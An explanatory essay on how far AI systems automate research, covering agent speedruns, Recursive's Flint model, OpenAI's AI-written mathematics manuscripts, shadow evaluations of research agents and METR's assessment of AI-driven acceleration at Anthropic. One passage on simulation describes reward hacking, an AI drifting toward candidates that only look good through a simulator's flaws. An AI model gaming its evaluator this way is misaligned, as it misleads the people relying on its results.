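The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be luck, but chance could explain the order of models next to each other. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model in the same harness were about 54 steps apart, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5. For most models, the researchers started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one, so a typical run would do worse than the table shows.

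Fable 5's progress slowed sharply after the first day. It saved 280 steps that day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. The run used about 1,670 GPU-hours and ended 126 steps short of the human record. At the later rate, matching the record would have taken more than three further days, and probably many more if progress kept slowing.

### Good experiments, few new ideas

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning changes resembled methods in the published literature, and most models came up with the same ones. The models combined several techniques and removed ones that had stopped helping, which is far more than adjusting settings. Prime Intellect concludes that the stronger models ran better experiments and understood the results better.

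This matters partly because training runs are noisy. The margin in the record rule implies that the loss from a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If a change truly lowers the loss by 0.001, an agent that trains once with the change and once without it will still see a higher loss with the change about 29% of the time, and may discard it. With eight runs of each version, that falls to about 6%, but the comparison takes eight times as much compute.

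The weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or treated their own programming errors as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice missed a useful technique this way. The stronger models usually repeated borderline tests three times, and did all eight runs only when the result looked promising. They also retested rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed. For example, Opus 5 set a record by returning to an optimiser setting it had already explored. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

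The noise estimate Prime Intellect gave the agents was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a run with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPUs don't always perform calculations in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent can therefore compare two versions on the same seed and detect smaller gains without using more compute.

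Some agents also followed good research practice by testing ideas in small simulations before using the GPUs. Kimi K3, for example, found a mathematically cleaner version of one calculation in the optimiser, tried it in real training, and dropped it when the loss went up.

We can't tell from this experiment whether the models are unable to invent new methods. The starting code lacked many known improvements, so combining those was the quickest way to a better score, and agents had little reason to try something riskier. The task also restricted changes to the optimiser. Prime Intellect says it can't separate the effect of the task from a real limit on the models' ability. It found that agents without internet access were slightly more creative, perhaps because they spent less time on other people's entries.

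A harder test would start from the human record, where the known ideas have largely been used up. Recursive's speedrun result is closer to that test because its system had to beat the existing record, which it did by 2.8%. Results also depend on the setup. Prime Intellect cites another group, Intology, whose agents worked for about 2.7 days without internet access and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun.

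Even the successful changes may be of little use outside the competition. The model in the optimizer speedrun has 124 million parameters, and Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods developed there would work at larger scales. More runs on the same small model can't settle that question.

### Flint and the Eureka Machine

Recursive moved from benchmarks to a usable product on 21 October 2026, when it released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. In *Introducing Flint*, Recursive says its research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of the model, from the training data to the code that runs it. Socher had used the same name in July for a much more ambitious machine that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions, according to a transcript from AI Engineer.

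Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, and uses only 2.5 billion of its 40 billion parameters for each token. Recursive describes three parts of the work in detail:

- **Architecture.** The Eureka Machine started with a design that had 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and tried other arrangements. It projected that the final one would offer the best combination of speed and coding ability among those it had tested.
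- **Compression.** After training, it looked for ways to store the parameters with fewer bits. It cut the output layer to 4 bits, which developers usually avoid, and then trained the compressed model to imitate the 16-bit original. The compressed version scores within 0.7 points of the original on the company's tests.
- **Kernels.** It wrote programs for Apple and Nvidia chips, including one for Apple's that combines all the steps of producing a token.

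Socher said the low-bit work made Flint 71% smaller, according to Constantin (2026) in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. The figure is plausible, since 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 80 gigabytes, and a 71% reduction leaves about 23 gigabytes. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* reports that the compressed version of Flint's successor, Flint 1.1, takes up about 24 gigabytes.

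People still had a large part in the project. Recursive says a "small team of people and agents" built Flint in under four months. The company decided to make a coding model for laptops and chose the benchmarks the model should do well on. Menow's *Flint, une IA de programmation conçue avec l’aide d’autres agents* points out that it would be wrong to describe Flint as the work of an AI alone. That time is hard to judge without knowing how long the same team would have taken with ordinary coding agents and the same chips.

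Flint was also Recursive's first released model, so the Eureka Machine presumably relied on other firms' models while it developed Flint. This would complicate any later claim of recursion, because if the Eureka Machine does better next year, the reason may be a better model from another company rather than anything Recursive discovered. Recursive could check by running the old and new versions of its system with the same underlying model.

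The company offers Flint's speed as an example of how the system's improvements "build on one another". The gains do multiply. If activating a sixth fewer parameters made Flint 1.2 times as fast and better kernels made it 1.55 times as fast, together they would make it 1.86 times as fast. But the gains from any two independent improvements to the same product multiply in this way. The process would be recursive only if one improvement helped the Eureka Machine find the next, for instance if Flint ran inside the system and made its experiments cheaper. Recursive says it wants a research process that improves with each model it produces, and calls Flint the starting point.

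### How good Flint is

Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) reports that Flint scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It attributes the figures to the model card, the technical description that Recursive published with the weights. All three benchmarks consist of practical programming tasks, and Recursive ran the tests itself. The SWE-bench Pro v2 score needs particular caution because researchers designed the original SWE-bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, so it is odd that Flint did so much better on the second version of Pro.

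Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in independent tests, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Flint scores far lower, as one would expect of a model that fits on a laptop. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on this version of the benchmark, so it will not provide a comparable score for Flint. Recursive claims that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on its three coding benchmarks. It also claims that Flint rivals the coding performance of dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. It advises users to divide complex work into smaller tasks.

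The outside evidence is limited. Infobae reports that journalists at *Wired* used Flint for several days on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory, and that it handled small jobs well, such as a to-do list and a web-scraping tool. According to Constantin, Nvidia said the new kernels made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark machines without changing the model. As a chipmaker, Nvidia is well placed to measure this, but it has also invested in Recursive and sells the machines.

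The original Flint had a weakness that its first set of scores did not show. Coding agents have to give commands in an exact format, and a mistake can stop the whole task. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the original Flint completed 67% of tasks and Flint 1.1 completed 93.5%, according to company figures in ilSoftware.it. Recursive had run its SWE-bench tests with a different, simpler harness, in which Flint may have made fewer formatting mistakes.

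## What automating discovery would require beyond a fixed score

People set the goal and the measure of success for both the speedrun and Flint. Recursive wants to extend its methods to every science, but researchers often start without a goal or a measure of success. A system that automated discovery would have to choose a question worth asking, form the concepts needed to answer it, design a test and judge the result. It would also have to connect the result with what other people know and, in most sciences, run experiments in the physical world.

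### Choosing a question

AI has gone furthest beyond benchmarks in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either proof when OpenAI released them.

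An open problem is a question that people have already chosen and stated precisely. If others have tried and failed to solve it, the answer is more likely to be interesting. But we don't know who chose all of the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model poses problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If they are right, AI has started to take over choosing questions, the first step of the research loop, which would matter more for RSI than one more proof.

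People still chose which results were significant enough to publish. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This is one expert's view of a small part of the collection, but it suggests the model produces answers more easily than it produces ones mathematicians want.

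A list of the problems OpenAI's model couldn't solve would also help, by showing which kinds of problem are still out of reach. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish these problems, which the company says number in the thousands. The 372 families amount to less than a tenth of the 4,000 problems, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

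Sakana's AI Scientist, which works on machine learning, proposes its own questions within a subfield that a person names. It builds an archive of ideas and discards those too similar to published work, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. This checks whether an idea is new, but newness is little evidence that an idea matters, because most questions that nobody has asked are not worth asking.

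### Forming new concepts

Some questions are hard to answer, or even to state, with existing concepts. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that AI systems search well within a given set of concepts but rarely invent new ones and keep them for later use. They call this the "vocabulary gap". Their examples of concepts humans have invented include negative numbers, entropy and the gene.

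They count a new concept as useful if it shortens solutions across a whole family of problems, even after adding the length of its own definition, and also lets a search solve some problems that it could not solve before with the same budget.

If each of 20 programs has 50 lines, including the same 12-line routine, a programmer can, for example, define the routine once and call it with a single line in each program. This cuts the total from 1,000 lines to 792. With only one program, the same change would increase the total from 50 lines to 51, so a separate definition saves lines only when the routine is reused.

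The second condition is about search. A search that can try 12 million programs written with ten symbols can cover every program up to seven symbols long, so it can't be sure of finding a nine-symbol solution. Adding an eleventh symbol that stands for a sequence of four symbols in that solution shortens it to six symbols. There are only about 1.9 million programs of that length or shorter, so the search can try them all.

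Cao and Yang's formula gives an unsolved problem an infinite solution length, so if any problem in a family was unsolvable before a new concept was added, the old total is infinite. Taken literally, the formula then counts any concept that makes the whole family solvable as a saving, however clumsy the concept is. Comparing lengths only for problems that were solvable both before and after would fix this flaw.

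There is some evidence for the gap. Cao and Yang cite analyses in which language models' research ideas mostly recombined existing ones. Separately, none of Prime Intellect's speedrun agents produced a fundamentally new method. But machines can form concepts in narrow settings. Cao and Yang describe DreamCoder, a program that solves tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into library functions and uses them on later tasks. It works in a formal language, and people supply the tasks and the evaluator.

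They support the general claim partly with a thought experiment. They ask whether a model that has never learned any mathematics would invent the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they say no current system could. The claim is plausible, but this example doesn't establish it, because researchers can't run the test on an ordinary language model, whose training data is full of numbers.

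OpenAI's mathematics results came after their paper and are a better test, since some old problems may have stayed open because nobody had the right concept. OpenAI published the first ten in August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from the literature without properly citing them. That looks like recombination, which also produces a lot of good human mathematics. If one of the October proofs holds up and other mathematicians start to use a concept from it, the vocabulary gap will look much smaller.

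Developers could also measure the gap by letting a model work on a family of problems, collecting the definitions it introduces and giving them to a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy solves new problems that it can't solve on the same budget without the definitions, the model has formed useful concepts. That result would also pass the test of recursion.

### Designing a test

The test Salvaggio describes, which uses research questions from unpublished papers, comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which calls the method a shadow evaluation. Because the papers aren't public, the agent can't look up the answer, and the authors who grade its work have spent months on the same question.

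Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it can handle. For each research question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and web access.

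The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Still, the original authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on an idea when it failed. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which its grader called a "proof by example".

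Small experiments are especially bad for ruling things out. If a new detector is better than the old one by half a standard deviation on average, a standard test at the 5% significance level would miss the improvement about 70% of the time with ten datasets. Reducing that to 20% would take 34 datasets.

Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the weak experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent found a real-world dataset to work with but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

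Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the graders mostly objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, and bias seems unlikely to explain a test that stopped 37 hours early.

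The choice of models is a bigger reason for caution. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model when the paper came out, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. In their trial runs, Opus 4.8 did worse without extended reasoning, so these skills improve when a model is used better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

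We also don't know how much AI progress needs this kind of research. A laboratory might improve its models for years by optimising known measures, and agents could speed up that work a great deal even if they can't write a good conference paper. The other sciences Recursive hopes to automate probably have fewer ready-made measures.

### Judging the result

Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a lot of feedback from AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. They apparently had a useful evaluator and failed to act on it, but we can't be sure how useful it was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected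 everything would have done just as well.

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to human peer review at a 2025 workshop on negative results at ICLR, another major AI conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, on an attempt to improve how neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew it, as planned. The workshop rejected the other two, on mislabelled data and pest detection (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025).

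The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three typical papers would have been accepted, and the chance of at least one acceptance would have been 97%. People had also picked the most promising ideas and papers at each stage, although they didn't edit them. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. The experiment shows that an AI could write an acceptable workshop paper in early 2025, but not that it could do so reliably.

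Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by disclosing all three of their submissions. Intology, the company whose agents later attempted the speedrun, had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of the ACL language-processing conference in 2025. However, people helped prepare the manuscript, and a single success is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

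To judge far more papers than people could read, Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision. They tested it on human papers from after the model's training data ended, and compared it with human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment:

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of bad papers accepted | 17% | 52% |
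| Share of good papers rejected | 52% | 17% |

Here, "good" and "bad" mean that the conference accepted or rejected the paper, and balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. The overall scores are equal, but the errors are very different. At the rates in the table, if a system writes 100 papers of which five are good, the Automated Reviewer would accept about four good papers and 49 bad ones, while the human reviewers would accept about two good papers and 16 bad ones. An automated laboratory that treated every accepted paper as established would build mostly on bad work in both cases, and more so with the Automated Reviewer.

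Mathematics has a much stronger evaluator in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean proof can contain "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step. The files for OpenAI's ten August results contained no such placeholders, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI attempted ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

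Only about 42% of the main results in the October release have Lean proofs, Infobae reports. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found these problems in an internal audit. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, since experts had barely begun to read the manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

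The sign error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. An error can spread this way in any system that builds on its own work. Jeff Clune, Recursive's co-founder and one of the AI Scientist's developers, hopes for communities of AI agents in which "each new discovery could build on the system's own prior discoveries", as quoted in his university's announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (UBC, 2026). If each discovery has a 95% chance of being right and each depends on the one before, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of being right throughout. Good checking is therefore more valuable when a research process relies more on its own earlier results.

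Even a complete Lean proof needs some human judgment. Lean checks that a statement follows from its definitions, but the definitions may not express what the mathematicians meant. For example, if a definition accidentally describes numbers that don't exist, it is easy to prove almost anything about them. Experts also have to assess a result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out.

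### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang's second argument, which they call the "verifier gap", covers two problems in judging significance. In the first, people know what would count as success but have to wait for the answer, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. In the second, no existing test can show the full value of a new idea. The value of entropy, for instance, became clear through later theories and technologies, so no score available when physicists first proposed the concept could have measured its value.

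They conclude that a truly open-ended system would have to revise its own standards as it worked, and they find no current system that clearly does so. This fits the mathematics release, where Lean could confirm a proof but Buzzard had to decide whether it was relevant. It fits Kirgis and colleagues' experiment less well, because the AI reviewers recognised the main weaknesses but the agents still failed to find better ideas.

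The second problem affects people too, since they can't foresee the full value of a concept either. Researchers cope by pursuing many different ideas and seeing which ones others pick up, as Cao and Yang acknowledge. A machine could do something similar by keeping an archive and counting how often later results rely on each idea, without having to predict which ideas will prove useful. But trying ideas again in new settings takes much more work than storing them. With 1,000 stored ideas there are already 499,500 pairs to try, so the system would still need good judgement about which combinations are worth testing.

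This makes the verifier gap mostly a matter of cost and time, but it's still a serious obstacle. A system that rewrote its own standards would also need an outside check on them.

### Connecting a result with what is known

A correct result is more useful if other researchers can tell what is new about it and how it relates to their work. The agents in the shadow evaluations did poorly at explaining this. Their papers cited 16 and 36 sources, compared with 52 and 69 in the original papers. One grader said an earlier paper had already used exactly the same method as the agent. The AI Scientist also sometimes gave inaccurate citations, even though it searches a database of papers while writing.

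Héctor Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the October manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work. But Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, Infobae reports. A proof that only a computer can follow settles whether a statement is true, but it gives mathematicians little to build on. Another AI might be able to build on it, which would help an automated research process but make that process harder for people to supervise.

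Poor attribution can also make a system look more independent than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. Claude may still have contributed something important, but a system that completes a discovery using four years of other people's findings has automated much less of the work than one that starts from public data.

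OpenAI faced a similar dispute that month over its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who were working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denied this. Complete logs of what a model received and when would help settle such cases. It would be even better to rerun the same model without the disputed material and see how far it gets.

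### Experiments in the physical world

Mathematics and machine learning have a great advantage over most other sciences because their experiments happen inside a computer. About 105,000 five-minute training runs can be done one after another in a year, compared with only eight six-week laboratory experiments.

A laboratory can partly make up for this by testing many candidates at once, but extra tests help less than extra rounds. In a simple model, each new candidate's score differs from the best so far by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If the best candidate in a round is an improvement, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

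| Search | Rounds | Candidates per round | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, one year | 8 | 100 | 20 points |
| Laboratory, one year | 8 | 1,000 | 26 points |
| Five-minute runs, four weeks | 8,000 | 1 | 3,200 points |

The last two rows use the same number of tests, but the gap between them is exaggerated, because a real search would run out of easy improvements long before it gained 3,200 points. The comparison between the first two rows is more realistic. Using ten times as many candidates increases the gain by less than a third, while halving the length of each experiment would double it.

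Cheaper AI does little to shorten the wait for experimental results. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, using AI to plan a cell experiment might cost a sixty-fourth as much after three years, but the cells would take just as long to grow.

Robots can speed up the physical handling in an experiment. Suppose a six-week experiment takes 12 days of preparing and measuring samples and 30 days of waiting for cells to grow. Robots that did the handling ten times as fast would cut the cycle from 42 days to about 31, enough for 11 rounds a year instead of eight. They would help far more in a chemistry experiment where the preparation takes a day and the reaction takes an hour.

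*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes a robotic system of this kind called GALILEO, which looks for new treatments. Software picks biological targets and designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Robots make the peptides and measure their effects on cells, and people check the findings by hand with different methods. The system then uses the results to choose its next targets, tests and designs.

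GALILEO went through five rounds of optimisation, a number autoresearch could complete in under half an hour. From these rounds, GALILEO derived a general design rule that Yang and colleagues call the "Amphiphilic Balance Grammar". If the rule makes the next search easier, it is a small example of discoveries that build on one another outside computing. Researchers could test this directly by designing new peptides with and without the rule, using the same number of experiments. Independent results would be particularly useful because Yang and colleagues built the system and are recruiting partners for their wider programme.

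Physical experiments are also harder to interpret. When a training run gives a strange result, an agent can repeat it on the same data with the same code. Yang and colleagues point out that when a laboratory experiment contradicts a theory, the theory may be wrong, the instrument may have given a wrong reading, or someone may have departed from the protocol. Each explanation calls for a different next step, and checking each one may take weeks. Robots help by doing the same thing every time and recording it, although they can also repeat the same mistake.

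Simulation can avoid much of the waiting if it's accurate enough. If ten of 10,000 possible drugs work, a simulator that passes 80% of those ten and 2% of the others would leave about 208 to test in the laboratory, including eight that work. The laboratory's success rate would rise from 0.1% to nearly 4%.

An AI that designs its own candidates and tries millions of them in a simulator can drift towards molecules that look excellent only because of a flaw in the simulation. This is another case of reward hacking, and experiments are needed to catch it. Archived measurements are a compromise between simulation and new experiments. The agents in the AIDE² weather test improved a physics-based forecasting model without waiting for new weather, because they could use records of past weather. However, archived data is only useful for questions that the original measurements cover.

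### How far success in AI research should carry over

Clune and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia believe that the technology behind the AI Scientist should work in other fields. Lu and colleagues set the condition that experiments can be run, either automatically or by people, and the data collected. They give automated chemistry laboratories as an example.

Some of an AI research system's skills should carry over easily to other sciences. Every science requires writing code, analysing data, searching the literature and keeping track of many experiments, and agents already do much of this well. Success should also carry over to fields where results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as formal mathematics, algorithm design and parts of engineering. The October manuscripts suggest that mathematics may even be ahead of AI research, because Lean can check a proof far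 more reliably than anyone can judge an AI paper.

Laboratory sciences should benefit more slowly, because experiments are a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's formula describes. An AI could partly get around this by choosing its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, but it would have to design informative tests and know when to abandon an approach. The agents in the shadow evaluations did both badly, and a system could set speedrun records every week without improving at either.

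AI can sometimes replace experiments, which is the best argument for expecting more. AI programs can predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out one at a time in the laboratory. But those programs learned from tens of thousands of shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. Few other sciences have such a large and consistent set of results, and where none exists, someone will have to do the experiments first.

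## Measurements of AI-driven research inside the large laboratories

AI research needs no cell cultures, and the largest AI companies use their own models heavily in it, so if AI is speeding up research anywhere, it should be doing so there. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it is, because the companies keep most of the relevant data secret. In October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how these companies are pursuing self-improving AI. TIME called the report "a rare look".

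Three weeks later, on 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Both conclusions are uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

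### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with a team equal to two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and often met two researchers whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject. The summary of the data that thezvi, the newsletter of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes from METR includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
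- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- training compute, staff numbers and records of which people were behind which advances
- the amount of code that staff merged, the company's spending on running agents, and internal surveys
- documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

The range of this data matters more than the number of interviews, because benchmark scores alone could have shown that the models were improving faster, but not whether the cause was AI, more chips or more researchers. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

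### A 1.9-fold rate

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If two models have no test in common, other models that took both sets of tests provide the link.

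METR found that Anthropic's models rose on this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave quite different answers, some of which appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a site that covers AI:

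| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest results from other methods | 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

If the figure were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. METR also considers other evidence in its overall judgement, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It suggests that the figure may have dropped to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

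According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the 1.7 comes from the technical description of Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump could come from an unusually large model. That explanation is less convincing if several later models stay on the steeper line, though three more models are still not many.

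A line with one bend also can't show whether the pace doubled once or is still rising. That question is more important for recursion, because a single doubling would not mean that later improvements were getting easier. METR says some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, which is weak evidence that the acceleration is continuing.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR had thought any large acceleration unlikely. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so doubling the pace would require a remarkable increase in inputs other than compute.

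METR is confident that the most ordinary explanation, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. If compute growth had supplied half of the earlier pace and still contributed the same amount, the other half, mostly better algorithms and data, would have to be moving 2.8 times as fast for the total to reach 1.9 times the earlier pace.

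METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and other causes contribute 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9, so AI speeds up its progress by a factor of about 1.6.

The 80% is a judgement, not a calculation. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The public part of the case is largely that training compute did not speed up, that Anthropic uses AI extensively in its research, and that staff describe gains large enough to have doubled the pace. Ruling out compute still leaves other possible causes. For example, if people at Anthropic found a much better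 method of reinforcement learning on their own, that would also speed up progress without using more chips.

METR accepts part of this objection. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the faster trend began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The estimate for October 2026 could therefore be right even if AI did not start the faster trend.

### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

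Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing independently. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic has therefore not reached recursive self-improvement by its own definition, which requires full autonomy.

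That doesn't rule out recursion that still involves people, and METR's assessment is the best public evidence that this is happening at a large laboratory. But the assessment doesn't show that the gains outpace the growing difficulty of research, which self-sustaining recursion would require.

METR looked for limits that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This matters to the dispute over whether labour can replace compute, because METR saw internal figures that Whitfill and Wu had to estimate. If compute for experiments were already a hard limit, extra AI labour should have achieved little.

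However, METR changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. Twelve months is also a short period, and a laboratory could have enough chips for another year of faster progress but run short the year after.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR's conclusions did depend on the removed material. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to take much of the support for them on trust.

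According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be particularly useful. If models improved faster while compute grew at the same rate, algorithms or data must have improved faster too, and readers could use the estimates to check whether algorithmic progress rose enough to explain the difference. Readers also can't see how much AI sped up pretraining compared with reinforcement learning, or why METR thinks no bottleneck is close.

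Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how it fits together.

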